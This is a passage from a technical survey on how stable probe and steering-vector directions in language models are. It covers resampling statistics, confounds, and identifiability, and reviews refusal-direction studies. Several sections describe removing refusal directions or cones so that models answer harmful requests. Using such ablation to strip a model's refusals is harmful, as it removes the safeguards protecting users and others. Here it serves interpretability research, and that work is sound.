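Tuning the penalty improved both stability and accuracy, so the fixed penalty was probably too weak in most settings. RAPTOR was about seven points more accurate than the mean difference, but its direction was less stable. Part of the accuracy gap may reflect the threshold and not the direction, because the mean-difference classifier split the classes halfway between their averages. The xRFM cosines are not quite comparable with the others, since Gao and colleagues computed them on standardised activations and the others on raw ones.

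All the cosines are too high as estimates of what fresh data would give. Two refits that each keep 80% of the data share 64% of the full dataset on average. For a mean difference from $N$ examples per class, the expected cosine between refits is

$$c = \frac{1 + \tau/N}{1 + 1.25\,\tau/N},$$

which never falls below 0.8, even if the classes don't differ at all. Solving for $\tau/N$ shows that two fresh samples of the original size would have a cosine of about $5 - 4/c$. The median of 0.99 then becomes 0.96, which is still excellent. But on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, the mean difference had a cosine of 0.93 in two of the three models, and this becomes only 0.70.

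The conversion assumes independent examples, but CounterFact has several statements about the same subject. Dropping statements at random leaves most subjects in both refits, so even 0.70 may be too high. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject on the same side of the split, RAPTOR's accuracy lead over xRFM on this dataset, at each method's best layer, shrank from 1.9 percentage points to 0.01.

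Trained probes are not simple averages, so the conversion doesn't apply to them directly, and some had cosines below 0.8. Gao and colleagues offer a theory for ridge-penalised logistic probes instead. It assumes Gaussian activations with equal variance in all directions, and lets the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. If a fitted probe has a component $\alpha$ along the true direction and a component of length $\sigma$ perpendicular to it, two probes from independent samples have a cosine of about

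$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2} .$$

This is the mean-difference formula with $\sigma^2/\alpha^2$ in place of $\tau/n$, and the penalty affects stability by changing $\sigma^2/\alpha^2$. The theory assumes equal variances, which make the mean difference and the best probe point in the same direction, so it leaves out the bias that a penalty introduces when variances are unequal. Gao and colleagues compared the theory's predicted accuracy with measured accuracy as they varied the number of examples. After they chose the best-fitting penalty for each setting, the median rank correlation was 0.86. They did not test the cosine formula on independent samples.

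## Resampling the data and reading the result

The formulas for sampling error assume independent examples and, for trained probes, idealised activations. Re-estimating the direction from other data avoids most of these assumptions. The result depends on what changed between the two estimates, so a useful test changes one thing at a time.

### A resampling procedure

1. Fix the checkpoint, layer, token position, centring and units. If a selection step chose the layer, as it did for Arditi and colleagues, keep that layer for all comparisons and report separately how often the selection would choose it again.
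2. Group related prompts. Prompts that share a template, topic, speaker or user belong together, and every later step draws whole groups.
3. Split the groups at random into two halves, estimate the direction from each half and compare the results. Average over about 100 splits. All the splits reuse the same prompts, so their spread does not show how much the average would vary in a newly collected dataset.
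4. Draw bootstrap samples, each with as many groups as the original data, drawn with replacement. These are most useful for intervals around quantities such as an AUROC or a false-positive rate.
5. Run the same code many times with shuffled labels, swapping them within pairs if the data are paired.
6. Repeat the estimate with other prompt wordings and, for a trained probe, with other optimiser seeds.
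7. Report separately the cosine between vectors, the overlap between subspaces and the agreement in function on fresh prompts.

Bootstrap cosines are easy to misread because each bootstrap sample reuses the original data. A bootstrap mean difference contains the original sampling error plus a second error of about the same size. With $x = \tau/n$, the noise-to-signal ratio from the previous section, its cosine with the original estimate is about

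$$\sqrt{\frac{1+x}{1+2x}},$$

and the cosine between two bootstrap estimates is about the square of that. If the classes do not differ at all, these cosines are still 0.71 and 0.5.

Different patterns of agreement have different likely causes.

| Result | Likely cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds disagree on the same data | Training stopped early, or several solutions fit equally well | Train to convergence before comparing anything else |
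| Single axes disagree but subspaces agree | Nearly equal eigenvalues | Use and report the subspace |
| Vectors from two halves disagree but their scores agree | The vectors differ mainly where activations vary little | A monitor may be fine, but steering needs its own test |
| Halves agree but prompt wordings disagree | The direction depends on the format | Test in the format that the application will use |
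| Halves agree but data from another source disagree | The direction includes something specific to the source | Look for a confound |

### How fast steering vectors converge

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun measured how steering vectors converge as the sample grows, using 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair consisted of one question with two answers, only one of which matched the target behaviour. For each dataset, Braun averaged the differences in activation at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat over 500 pairs to get a reference vector. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

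The overlap with the reference raises these cosines, and pure noise would give 0.55 at 150 pairs. Under the earlier formula for overlapping samples, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a $\tau$ of about 24. A vector from 150 pairs would then have a cosine of 0.93 with the population direction, and two vectors from independent sets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of 0.86 with each other. The correction from 0.95 to 0.93 is small, so Braun's conclusion that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these datasets is reasonable.

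Another of Braun's measurements makes it possible to predict convergence without resampling. It is the ratio $M$ of the average length of the individual differences to the length of the steering vector. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel and $M$ is large. The total variance of the differences is their mean squared length minus the squared length of their mean. If their lengths vary little, this gives

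$$\tau \approx M^2 - 1 .$$

The ratio was near 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of 3, and above 4 for the hardest, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of at least 15. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the population direction would therefore take roughly 30 pairs for the easiest datasets and at least 140 for the hardest. Consistent with this, Braun found that vectors for the easily steered datasets converged faster.

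### Seven prompt types

Braun also used these datasets to compare the seven prompt formats described earlier, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The highest values, 0.61 and above, were between formats that combined a filled-in answer with instructions, worked examples or both. Sampling error cannot explain the low values, because with a $\tau$ of 24, two independent vectors from 250 pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.91.

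The vectors nevertheless performed similarly on average. Every format increased the model's average preference for the target answer, and none was consistently the best. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy to steer with the others. This correlation exceeded 0.8 for many pairs of formats.

Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. Depending on the format, steering moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, and these were not always the same questions. The effects of the format with only worked examples were negatively correlated with those of many other formats. The formats therefore give similar results for which behaviours are easy to steer, but they are not interchangeable on a given prompt. Braun tested all the vectors in a single format, with the answer filled in, and notes that this could favour vectors trained in that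 format.

The format also affected how quickly the vectors converged. When the prompts contained an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference on most datasets. These vectors did not steer better than the others. A likely explanation is that contrasting instructions add much the same difference to every pair, which lengthens the mean difference and lowers $\tau$ whether or not the added part is related to the behaviour.

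### Refusal directions in three model families

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three post-training methods. They computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, then resampled the prompts 64 times. The bootstrap cosines stayed above 0.9, except in early-to-middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8.

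Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether they compared each resample with the full-sample direction or with other resamples. The difference matters a great deal for low cosines. If the resamples were as large as the original dataset, a bootstrap cosine of 0.75 between resamples implies a cosine of 0.82 between the full-sample and population directions. If the comparison was with the full-sample direction, the implied cosine is only 0.47, and a bootstrap cosine of 0.7 is no better than noise. A bootstrap cosine of 0.9 implies 0.94 if resamples were compared with each other and 0.88 if they were compared with the full-sample direction, so the result for most layers holds either way.

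They also ranked attention heads and MLP blocks by their causal effect on refusal and bootstrapped the ranking 1,000 times. The average rank correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.39 to 0.93. The two lowest values, 0.39 and 0.45, came from Gemma models whose refusal directions were stable. Many components in those models had similar effects, so small changes in the data reordered them, much as they reorder nearly equal eigenvalues. A stable direction therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking of the components that produce it.

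Labels can also vary between runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma model twice with matched settings and found that it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in the first run but answered them in the second. If the classes depend on whether the model refused, a resampling test should regenerate the responses as well as redraw the prompts.

### Vectors built from SAE features

A steering vector can be more stable than the features used to build it. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of SAE features in successive layers that are active on the same prompts and have similar decoder vectors. They keep the 30 pairs most specific to a behaviour and average the decoder vectors of the paired features at each layer to get that layer's steering vector. To test stability in Gemma-2-2B, they twice drew new target and contrast prompts from fixed pools.

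| Agreement between the two draws | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links as a fraction of all links found | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Shared features as a fraction of all features found | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour score | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

With 30 links per draw, the first row corresponds to 26 shared links for toxic text and 22 for sycophancy. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the vectors' greater stability to averaging, since replacing a few features changes the mean of their decoder vectors little.

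Two draws provide only one comparison, and other results in the same paper are less favourable. The cosines between the resampled vectors and the vector from the original data were 0.83 for toxic text and 0.77 for sycophancy. The resampled vectors appear to come from the same two draws, because the behavioural results are identical.

Changing only the contrast prompts had a larger effect. With ordinary web text as the contrast, the toxicity vector had a cosine of 0.60 with the original and still worked, reducing toxicity by 0.118 instead of 0.167. The sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.35 with the original and no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so a contrast with ordinary text cannot separate sycophancy from the question format. But even new contrast prompts from the same domain lowered the sycophancy effect from 0.070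 to 0.014. The small spread between the two draws therefore makes this vector look more reproducible than it is.

### Separating the causes of disagreement

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), a study of human preferences, separates the causes most clearly. The researchers used activations from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is trained to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. They fitted a direction intended to score the preferred response in each pair higher. Their method combines a direction shared by all users with adjustments for individual users, but the adjustments did not improve accuracy. The stability tests below concern the shared direction and use data from 941 people in the Community Alignment dataset.

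| What changed | Cosine | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, after 1,500 training steps | 0.82 (range 0.68–0.97) | 68.0% |
| Seed, after 10,000 steps | 0.9999 | 68.1% |
| Training and test split | 0.86 | 67.9% |
| Disjoint halves of the users | 0.37 | 67.0% across halves, 67.2% within |

After 1,500 steps, training with ten different seeds seemed to have produced several different solutions. The differences disappeared with longer training, so they were caused by unfinished optimisation. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points between the two tests, so it was almost useless for detecting the problem.

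The 0.86 across splits is high partly because the training sets overlapped. If each contained 60% of the data, as in the study's main experiments, any two would share 60% of their pairs on average. The mean-difference formulas then imply a cosine of 0.66 between independent training sets of the same size, and about 0.50 between sets half as large. A trained direction may not follow these formulas exactly, but they suggest that overlap and sample size account for most of the drop from 0.86 to 0.37. Differences between people may explain the rest, because the splits divided conversations from the same users, while the two halves had no users in common.

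A cosine of 0.37 means the directions from the two halves were 68 degrees apart. Yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's preferences almost as well as that half's own direction did. The shared label would produce a correlation of only about 0.16 for normally distributed scores with an accuracy of 67%, so it cannot account for this agreement. The next section explains how such different directions can give such similar scores.

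Even so, a correlation of 0.92 implies that the two directions give different winners in about one pair in eight, if their scores are roughly normal and centred near zero. The matching accuracies don't show these disagreements, because each direction is right on some pairs where the other is wrong.

The low cosine also makes the direction hard to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for named concepts such as confidence and fluency. The cosines were at most 0.08 in absolute value, though several were larger than random directions would give. But a direction that differs by 68 degrees between groups of users could easily gain or lose such small components, so the comparison should be repeated on disjoint groups.

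As a control, they flipped the label of each pair with probability one half and refitted the direction. The new direction had a cosine of −0.01 with the original and an accuracy of 49.8%. The accuracy is more informative, because the cosine of a shuffled-label direction averages zero anyway. In a second control, they planted a known fluency direction in the data, and the fit recovered it with a cosine above 0.99, so the method can find a strong direction when the data contain one.

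Directions functioned much less consistently when they were fitted to data from different sources, which splitting either dataset in half would not have shown. A direction fitted to PRISM, a second preference dataset, had a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the Community Alignment direction, and the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.61. On held-out Community Alignment pairs, the PRISM direction was 59.8% accurate, compared with 70.5% for the Community Alignment direction and 63.6% for the reward model's own output.

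### Stable directions that track the wrong property

Resampling draws new examples from the same source. If some other property accompanies the label in every example, it will also accompany the label in every resample, so the estimated direction will be stable but wrong.

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting difference in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method they used as a baseline. The code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text. The fitted directions detected this formatting, so accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. It fell to about 59% once both kinds of response had the same format.

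Such a direction would pass every test in the procedure that uses only this dataset, because the brackets appear in both halves, in every bootstrap sample and in the held-out pairs. Shuffling the labels would also destroy the effect, just as it would for a real preference.

The source of the text can have a subtler influence. For each of six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions to write pairs of responses that differed in that concept. They computed a mean difference from each model's text. The last column of the table gives the highest cosine that sampling noise would allow if both sources had the same population direction, calculated from the split-half cosines with the Spearman–Brown formula.

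| Concept | Split-half cosine, first and second source | Cosine between sources | Limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.85, 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| Confidence | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fluency | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Diversity | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Creativity | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

All 12 directions were stable within their source, but the two directions for repetition pointed in partly opposite ways. Both sets of text looked correct on inspection. Eldagla and colleagues recommend keeping the generating model fixed and reporting it, or averaging the direction over several generating models. Averaging is better if the direction should represent the concept in general, because it reduces the effect of whatever is specific to one model.

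Researchers can also test for confounds that they are able to measure. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, did this for a model that generates molecules as strings of symbols. They used linear probes to find directions for chemical properties, but the activations also strongly encoded the length of the string and the counts of certain symbols. For each property, they therefore fitted a predictor $g(C)$ that used only these string statistics $C$, and trained a new probe on what was left:

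$$y_{\text{res}} = y - g(C).$$

If a probe predicts $y$ well but $y_{\text{res}}$ poorly, much of its success came from the string statistics. They also moved along each direction, decoded the resulting molecules and checked whether the property had changed as intended.

For a refusal probe, $C$ could include the prompt's length, topic and source dataset. This only removes confounds that the researcher measured. If a confound matches the label perfectly, as the brackets did, this method cannot separate the two, because accounting for the confound leaves nothing to predict. The researcher then needs new data that break the link, such as harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

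### Choosing the rank of a steering subspace

When a concept needs several directions, the researcher also has to decide how many to keep. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B so that Hindi or Spanish became its default language. They compared the SAE features for text with the same meaning in English and the target language, and applied a singular value decomposition to the differences at each layer. They then used the eigengap and the effective rank to choose a compact subspace.

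Resampling can test such a choice. For each rank $k$, the researcher computes the leading subspace from each half of the data and measures how much the two subspaces overlap. Suppose the population covariance has eigenvalues of 10, 8 and 3, followed by a hundred of 0.5, and each half contains 200 independent examples. For Gaussian data, the first-order formula from the section on eigengaps gives approximately these values.

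| Rank $k$ | Gap after $k$ | Overlap between halves | Angle between the last direction kept and the other half's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74 | 31° |
| 2 | 5 | 0.93 | 17° |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 29° |
| 4 | 0 | 0.66 | Close to 90° |

The covariance matrix from each half has a sampling error $\|E\|$ of a little over 2. The gap of 5 after the second direction is just over twice that, and all the other gaps are too small, so the gap rule selects $k = 2$, which also has the highest overlap. But the rule is conservative. The overlap of 0.88 at $k = 3$ is far above the chance level of 0.03, so a researcher could keep the third direction if it clearly improved steering on separate prompts. The fourth direction is arbitrary, yet the average overlap at $k = 4$ is still 0.66, so a researcher should also report the largest principal angle.

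Swapping labels within pairs does not provide a baseline for this method. A swap changes the difference $d_i$ to $-d_i$, but the decomposition of uncentred differences depends on

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^\top ,$$

which stays exactly the same. High overlap therefore shows that the differences vary along consistent dimensions, but these dimensions may have nothing to do with the concept. A better baseline uses pairs that do not differ in the concept. In the language example, these could be two English paraphrases of the same sentence. Directions that also appear in the paraphrase subspace probably reflect general variation in wording and not the change of language.

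To check how firmly the data support the chosen rank, the researcher can draw bootstrap samples of whole prompt groups, repeat the entire selection on each sample, and record how often each $k$ is selected. The overlap between a bootstrap subspace and the full-sample subspace is a less reliable guide, because the two share data, which inflates the overlap just as it inflates bootstrap cosines. If the selection alternates between two ranks, it is best to report results for both and to use the same $k$ on each side of every comparison.

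## When different directions have the same effect

The preference directions that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to two halves of their users were 68 degrees apart, yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. Both numbers can hold if each direction combines a shared part $s$ with a part of its own, $u_1$ or $u_2$, that lies where the data vary little. Suppose that these parts are perpendicular and contribute uncorrelated scores, and that $u_1$ and $u_2$ match in length and variance. Writing $u$ for either one,

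$$\cos = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|u\|^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{s^\top\Sigma s}{s^\top\Sigma s+u^\top\Sigma u}.$$

A cosine of 0.37 means that $u$ has 1.7 times the squared length of $s$. A correlation of 0.92 means that $u$ adds 0.087 times as much variance to the scores as $s$ does. For both to hold, the data's variance along $u$ would need to be about a twentieth of its variance along $s$, which is a modest difference for activations.

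So a low cosine similarity between two directions does not show that they track different concepts. Two steering vectors can also change behaviour equally without pointing the same way. A steering vector's effect depends on how strongly the later layers respond to its direction, not on how much the activations vary along it.

### Why behaviour cannot identify a steering vector

A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different observations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors fail this test:

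1. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation of a prompt $x$ at one layer. If $\alpha$ is small, the logits, which are the model's scores for possible next tokens, change by about $\alpha J(x)v$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each activation coordinate.
2. Suppose some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)v_0 = 0$, so that it lies in the null space of the Jacobian. Then $J(x)(v+v_0) = J(x)v$, and both vectors change the logits equally.
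3. The same holds for any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$, including some that are almost perpendicular to it.

Different directions can also have nearly the same effect. For example, if a logit changes by 2 per unit of the first coordinate and by 0.02 per unit of the second, adding the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ changes it by 2 and 2.06 respectively, although the vectors are about 72 degrees apart.

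However, the proof does not guarantee that a suitable $v_0$ exists. A vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so the Jacobian may have no exact null space. The Jacobian also differs between prompts, and the same $v_0$ would have to work for all of them. If each prompt's Jacobian had rank 60, and the directions were unrelated across prompts, 69 prompts would cover all 4,096 dimensions and leave no possible $v_0$. Real prompts probably share many of these directions, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not prove that they do.

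Different steering vectors can have the same measured effect even if every direction affects the logits. Suppose a researcher summarises behaviour in one number, such as the average formality of the outputs. To first order, steering changes this number by $\alpha g^\top v$, where $g$ is its average gradient. Adding any vector perpendicular to $g$ to $v$ doesn't alter this change, so $d-1$ dimensions are free. With $m$ separate measurements, at least $d-m$ remain free. One behavioural score therefore cannot identify a unique steering vector, but more detailed measurements narrow the choice.

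Both arguments concern only what a researcher can learn from outputs. The activations still determine the mean difference uniquely, but they do not establish whether the model relies on that vector or on another with the same effect.

### Experiments with altered steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer of each. They computed mean differences from 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors and used existing classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. They measured differences with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

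| What they compared with steering by $v$ | Result |
|---|---|
| $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, ten draws | Average $d$ between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on trait and model |
| The same with 50 draws | 0.08 to 0.29; above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama |
| The first principal component instead of $v$ | $d$ of at most 0.25 in size, with cosines to $v$ from −0.54 to 0.32 |
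| $v$ plus a perpendicular vector, on three kinds of prompt | Mostly small, but about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt |

The first test used 100 prompts. Two independent groups of that size would typically differ by a $d$ of about 0.11 by chance, so the overall averages of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen are consistent with the random vectors having no effect on the classifiers. But the test was easy to pass. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to $g$ too, so adding it would barely change the score even if it changed many other things about the output. The added vectors also had length one, while the formula for $v$ does not fix its length. If $v$ was ten units long, for example, adding a random vector turned it by only 6 degrees.

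The principal components are a more interesting case because they came from a real method. For sentiment in Llama, the principal component pointed partly away from the mean difference, yet $d$ was only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence of equivalence, but it could also mean that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much. Unsteered outputs would show which explanation is right, but the reported effect sizes for this comparison do not include them.

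Their explanation for the values near 0.7, greater classifier variance for those two traits, doesn't work because dividing by a larger standard deviation makes $d$ smaller. The perpendicular vectors did seem to affect these traits, even on the kind of prompt used to produce the steering vector.

The logits provide a more direct test. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with $v+v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is perpendicular to $v$ and equally long. If the later layers barely responded to $v_\perp$, adding it would hardly change the logits. In Qwen, it changed them by 85% to 105% as much as steering with $v$ did, and in Llama by 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, the distance between the logits under $v$ and $v+v_\perp$ divided by the distance between those under $v$ and a random vector of equal length. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio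 of 0.71, because $v$ and a random vector are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as $v$ and $v+v_\perp$. The measured ratios ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, with an average of 0.71 in Qwen. The lower ratios in Llama suggest a somewhat weaker but still substantial response to the added vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space is also weak evidence. They counted the dimensions along which activations on 200 prompts hardly varied, and reported 94% for Llama and 86% to 88% for Qwen, though the formula they state gives over 98% and over 93%. Because 200 prompts can span at most 199 dimensions around their average, activations would show no variation along more than 90% of the dimensions in either model, regardless of how the model behaved. A dimension along which activations hardly vary may also still affect the output strongly when activations are steered along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath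 acknowledge that they did not check whether the dimensions with little variation are the same as those with little effect on the output.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, for most of the traits, many vectors have about the same effect on a classifier's average score. The outputs themselves differ, and the results cover two fairly small models at one depth each. The set of interchangeable vectors could be quite different near the output, where fewer layers separate the activation from the logits.

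In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) used another behavioural measure and also found that the method of construction mattered little. They steered models to mention a planted hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from four methods raised the rate of such mentions on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, by 24 to 28 percentage points. Two of these methods, a mean difference over real responses and one over templated responses, produced vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80. A vector from a different dataset also worked on the other datasets, although it did not align with their vectors. But the researchers chose the layer separately for each dataset, and this vector came from an earlier layer. The direction for a single concept changes between layers, so the low cosine similarity is weak evidence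 that the model has two ways to produce the behaviour.

### The best probe is rarely the best steering vector

A single dataset can also yield two directions for the same concept that have a low cosine similarity. Sadeghi and Becker's discriminant probes approach the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows, but close to the best setting for detection, the probe's cosine similarity with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46.

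The gap comes from the extra weight that the probe gives to low-variance dimensions. Adding the probe to an activation pushes it far along those dimensions, although the classes hardly differ in them. To get from the unregularised probe back to the way the classes differ, one multiplies by the covariance $\Sigma_h$ of all the activations:

$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu ,$$

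where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples and $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The factor in brackets is just a number, so the result points along the mean difference. In the first section's example, with variances of 1 and 9, the probe was $(1, 1/9)$ and multiplying by the variances gives back $(1, 1)$.

A fair comparison of steering vectors has to control for how much each one disturbs the model, since almost any direction has a large effect if pushed hard enough. Sadeghi and Becker measured this disturbance on 200 neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between next-token predictions with and without steering. They then compared all directions at the same divergence. The probe disturbed the model less per unit of length, so they could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along it, but this did not make up for its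 low cosine similarity with the mean difference. For truthfulness, the probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

If only movement along the mean difference matters, a direction's steering effect should depend on the relative strength of the push multiplied by the direction's cosine with the mean difference. This prediction matched the shape of the steering curve well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across the directions in each combination of model and concept. It underestimated some effects on sentiment and most effects in Gemma, so movement in other directions must sometimes help.

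To check whether the result depended on the layer, they repeated the comparison at ten depths in three models for truthfulness and sentiment. For each of the 60 combinations, they identified the directions within one standard error of the best for detection and those within one standard error of the best for steering. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detection directions in 59 cases, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer. Each comparison used only six directions, so the best directions are known only roughly.

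The exact optimum for steering was less robust. In the main experiment on sentiment, a direction partway between the probe and the mean difference had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. This advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering prompts used the same text. Also, directions that disturb neutral sentences equally may disturb the task itself by different amounts. Still, the two optima remained separate in all six combinations when the texts matched.

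A team that monitors and steers the same concept should therefore store and test two directions, a probe and a steering vector, because the stability of one is no evidence that the other is stable.

### One refusal direction, several, or a cone

Arditi and colleagues based their case for a single refusal direction on interventions. Removing one mean difference from the activations suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In six Qwen and Yi models, the directions they selected came from layers between 53% and 78% of the way through the model.

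*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to requests that lack necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Within a category, different samples of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts gave average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Some pools had at most 50 refused prompts, so two samples of 32 had to share at least 14, which inflates the within-category cosines. Even so, sampling error cannot explain why the cosines between categories are near 0.5. Differences in topic might explain it, since most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for contrast.

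When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the activations, all 11 raised Gemma's refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones. At that strength the model refuses almost everything, so refusal rates barely distinguish the directions, but the wording of the refusals differed. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led to refusals about the model's own limitations in all 25 test cases, while the general safety direction led to refusals on safety grounds in all 25.

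The directions also differed in what happened when they were removed. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma had refused, removing any single category's direction turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, whereas removing one direction computed from all categories together turned 81%. The best single category and the mixed direction reached 39% and 70% for Llama, and 74% and 87% for Qwen. One direction can therefore control most refusals if it is computed from prompts covering all the categories. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, which is in some tension with the mixed Gemma test, where removing it turned only 2% of refusals into answers.

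Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for effective directions by gradient descent. They trained a vector so that adding it caused refusal of harmless prompts, removing it led to answers to harmful ones, and removing it left answers to harmless prompts unchanged. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every combination

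$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of perpendicular unit vectors $b_i$, apart from zero. Unlike a subspace, it does not contain $-b_i$, which would have the opposite effect. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

Such cones are weaker evidence against a single direction than they seem. Suppose refusal depends only on movement along one vector $g$. We can always choose $N$ perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $g$, and every direction in their cone has at least that cosine with $g$. For $N = 5$ the minimum is 0.45, so adding a large enough multiple of any direction in the cone would cause refusal. The basis vectors would be the least effective directions, and they would become less effective as $N$ grew,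 much as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

Removing a direction is a harder test. If an activation lies along $g$, projecting out a vector with a cosine of 0.45 to $g$ reduces the activation's component along $g$ by only 20%. The reduction can be larger when activations also have a large constant component along that vector, so successful removal is not conclusive either.

Wollschläger and colleagues' best evidence for several mechanisms comes from a condition stricter than being perpendicular, which they call representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because later layers mix them, and the researchers showed that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.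 They then trained directions to satisfy the stricter condition and found several that still removed refusal, though each new one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the mean difference, while removing several mean differences from different layers did not. The researchers trained all of these directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated by steering with the mean difference, so they may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of answer.

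The multilingual study *Minionese* (2026) found one dominant direction within a cone. It fitted cones in three models based on how well each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. The first direction separated them clearly in English and less strongly in other languages. By the third dimension, the weakest directions in the cone barely separated them. These results measure detection, so they don't contradict the finding that several directions can change behaviour.

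The evidence fits one large shared component plus smaller ones that depend on the category and affect how the model refuses. It is less certain whether the smaller ones are separate mechanisms. Whether we treat them as separate determines what a stability test should compare.

- If refusal is one direction, the test is the split-half cosine of the mean difference, with the layer, token position and mixture of categories fixed. The mixture matters a great deal. If two categories have directions of equal length with a cosine of 0.5, changing the mixture from 80:20 to 20:80 turns the pooled direction by 38 degrees, even though neither category's direction has moved.
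- If there are several category directions, each needs its own split-half cosine. Principal angles can then show whether their span is stable.
- If refusal is a cone, overlap between subspaces is not enough. The cones built from $(b_1, b_2)$ and $(b_1, -b_2)$ span the same plane but have only the direction $b_1$ in common. The researcher should draw many directions from each run's cone, apply them to the same fresh prompts, and report the weakest results as well as the average. Several optimiser seeds are necessary too.

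### Restricting the choice

Many vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a claim about "the" direction needs a restriction beyond behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggested independence, sparsity and invariance as candidates, but did not test whether any of them leads to a unique vector.

The simplest restriction is to fix the estimator. The mean difference in activations for a stated layer, position and source of prompts has exactly one population value, so resampling can test how stable an estimate of it is. The result describes how activations differ between two sets of prompts, not which other vectors would steer equally well.

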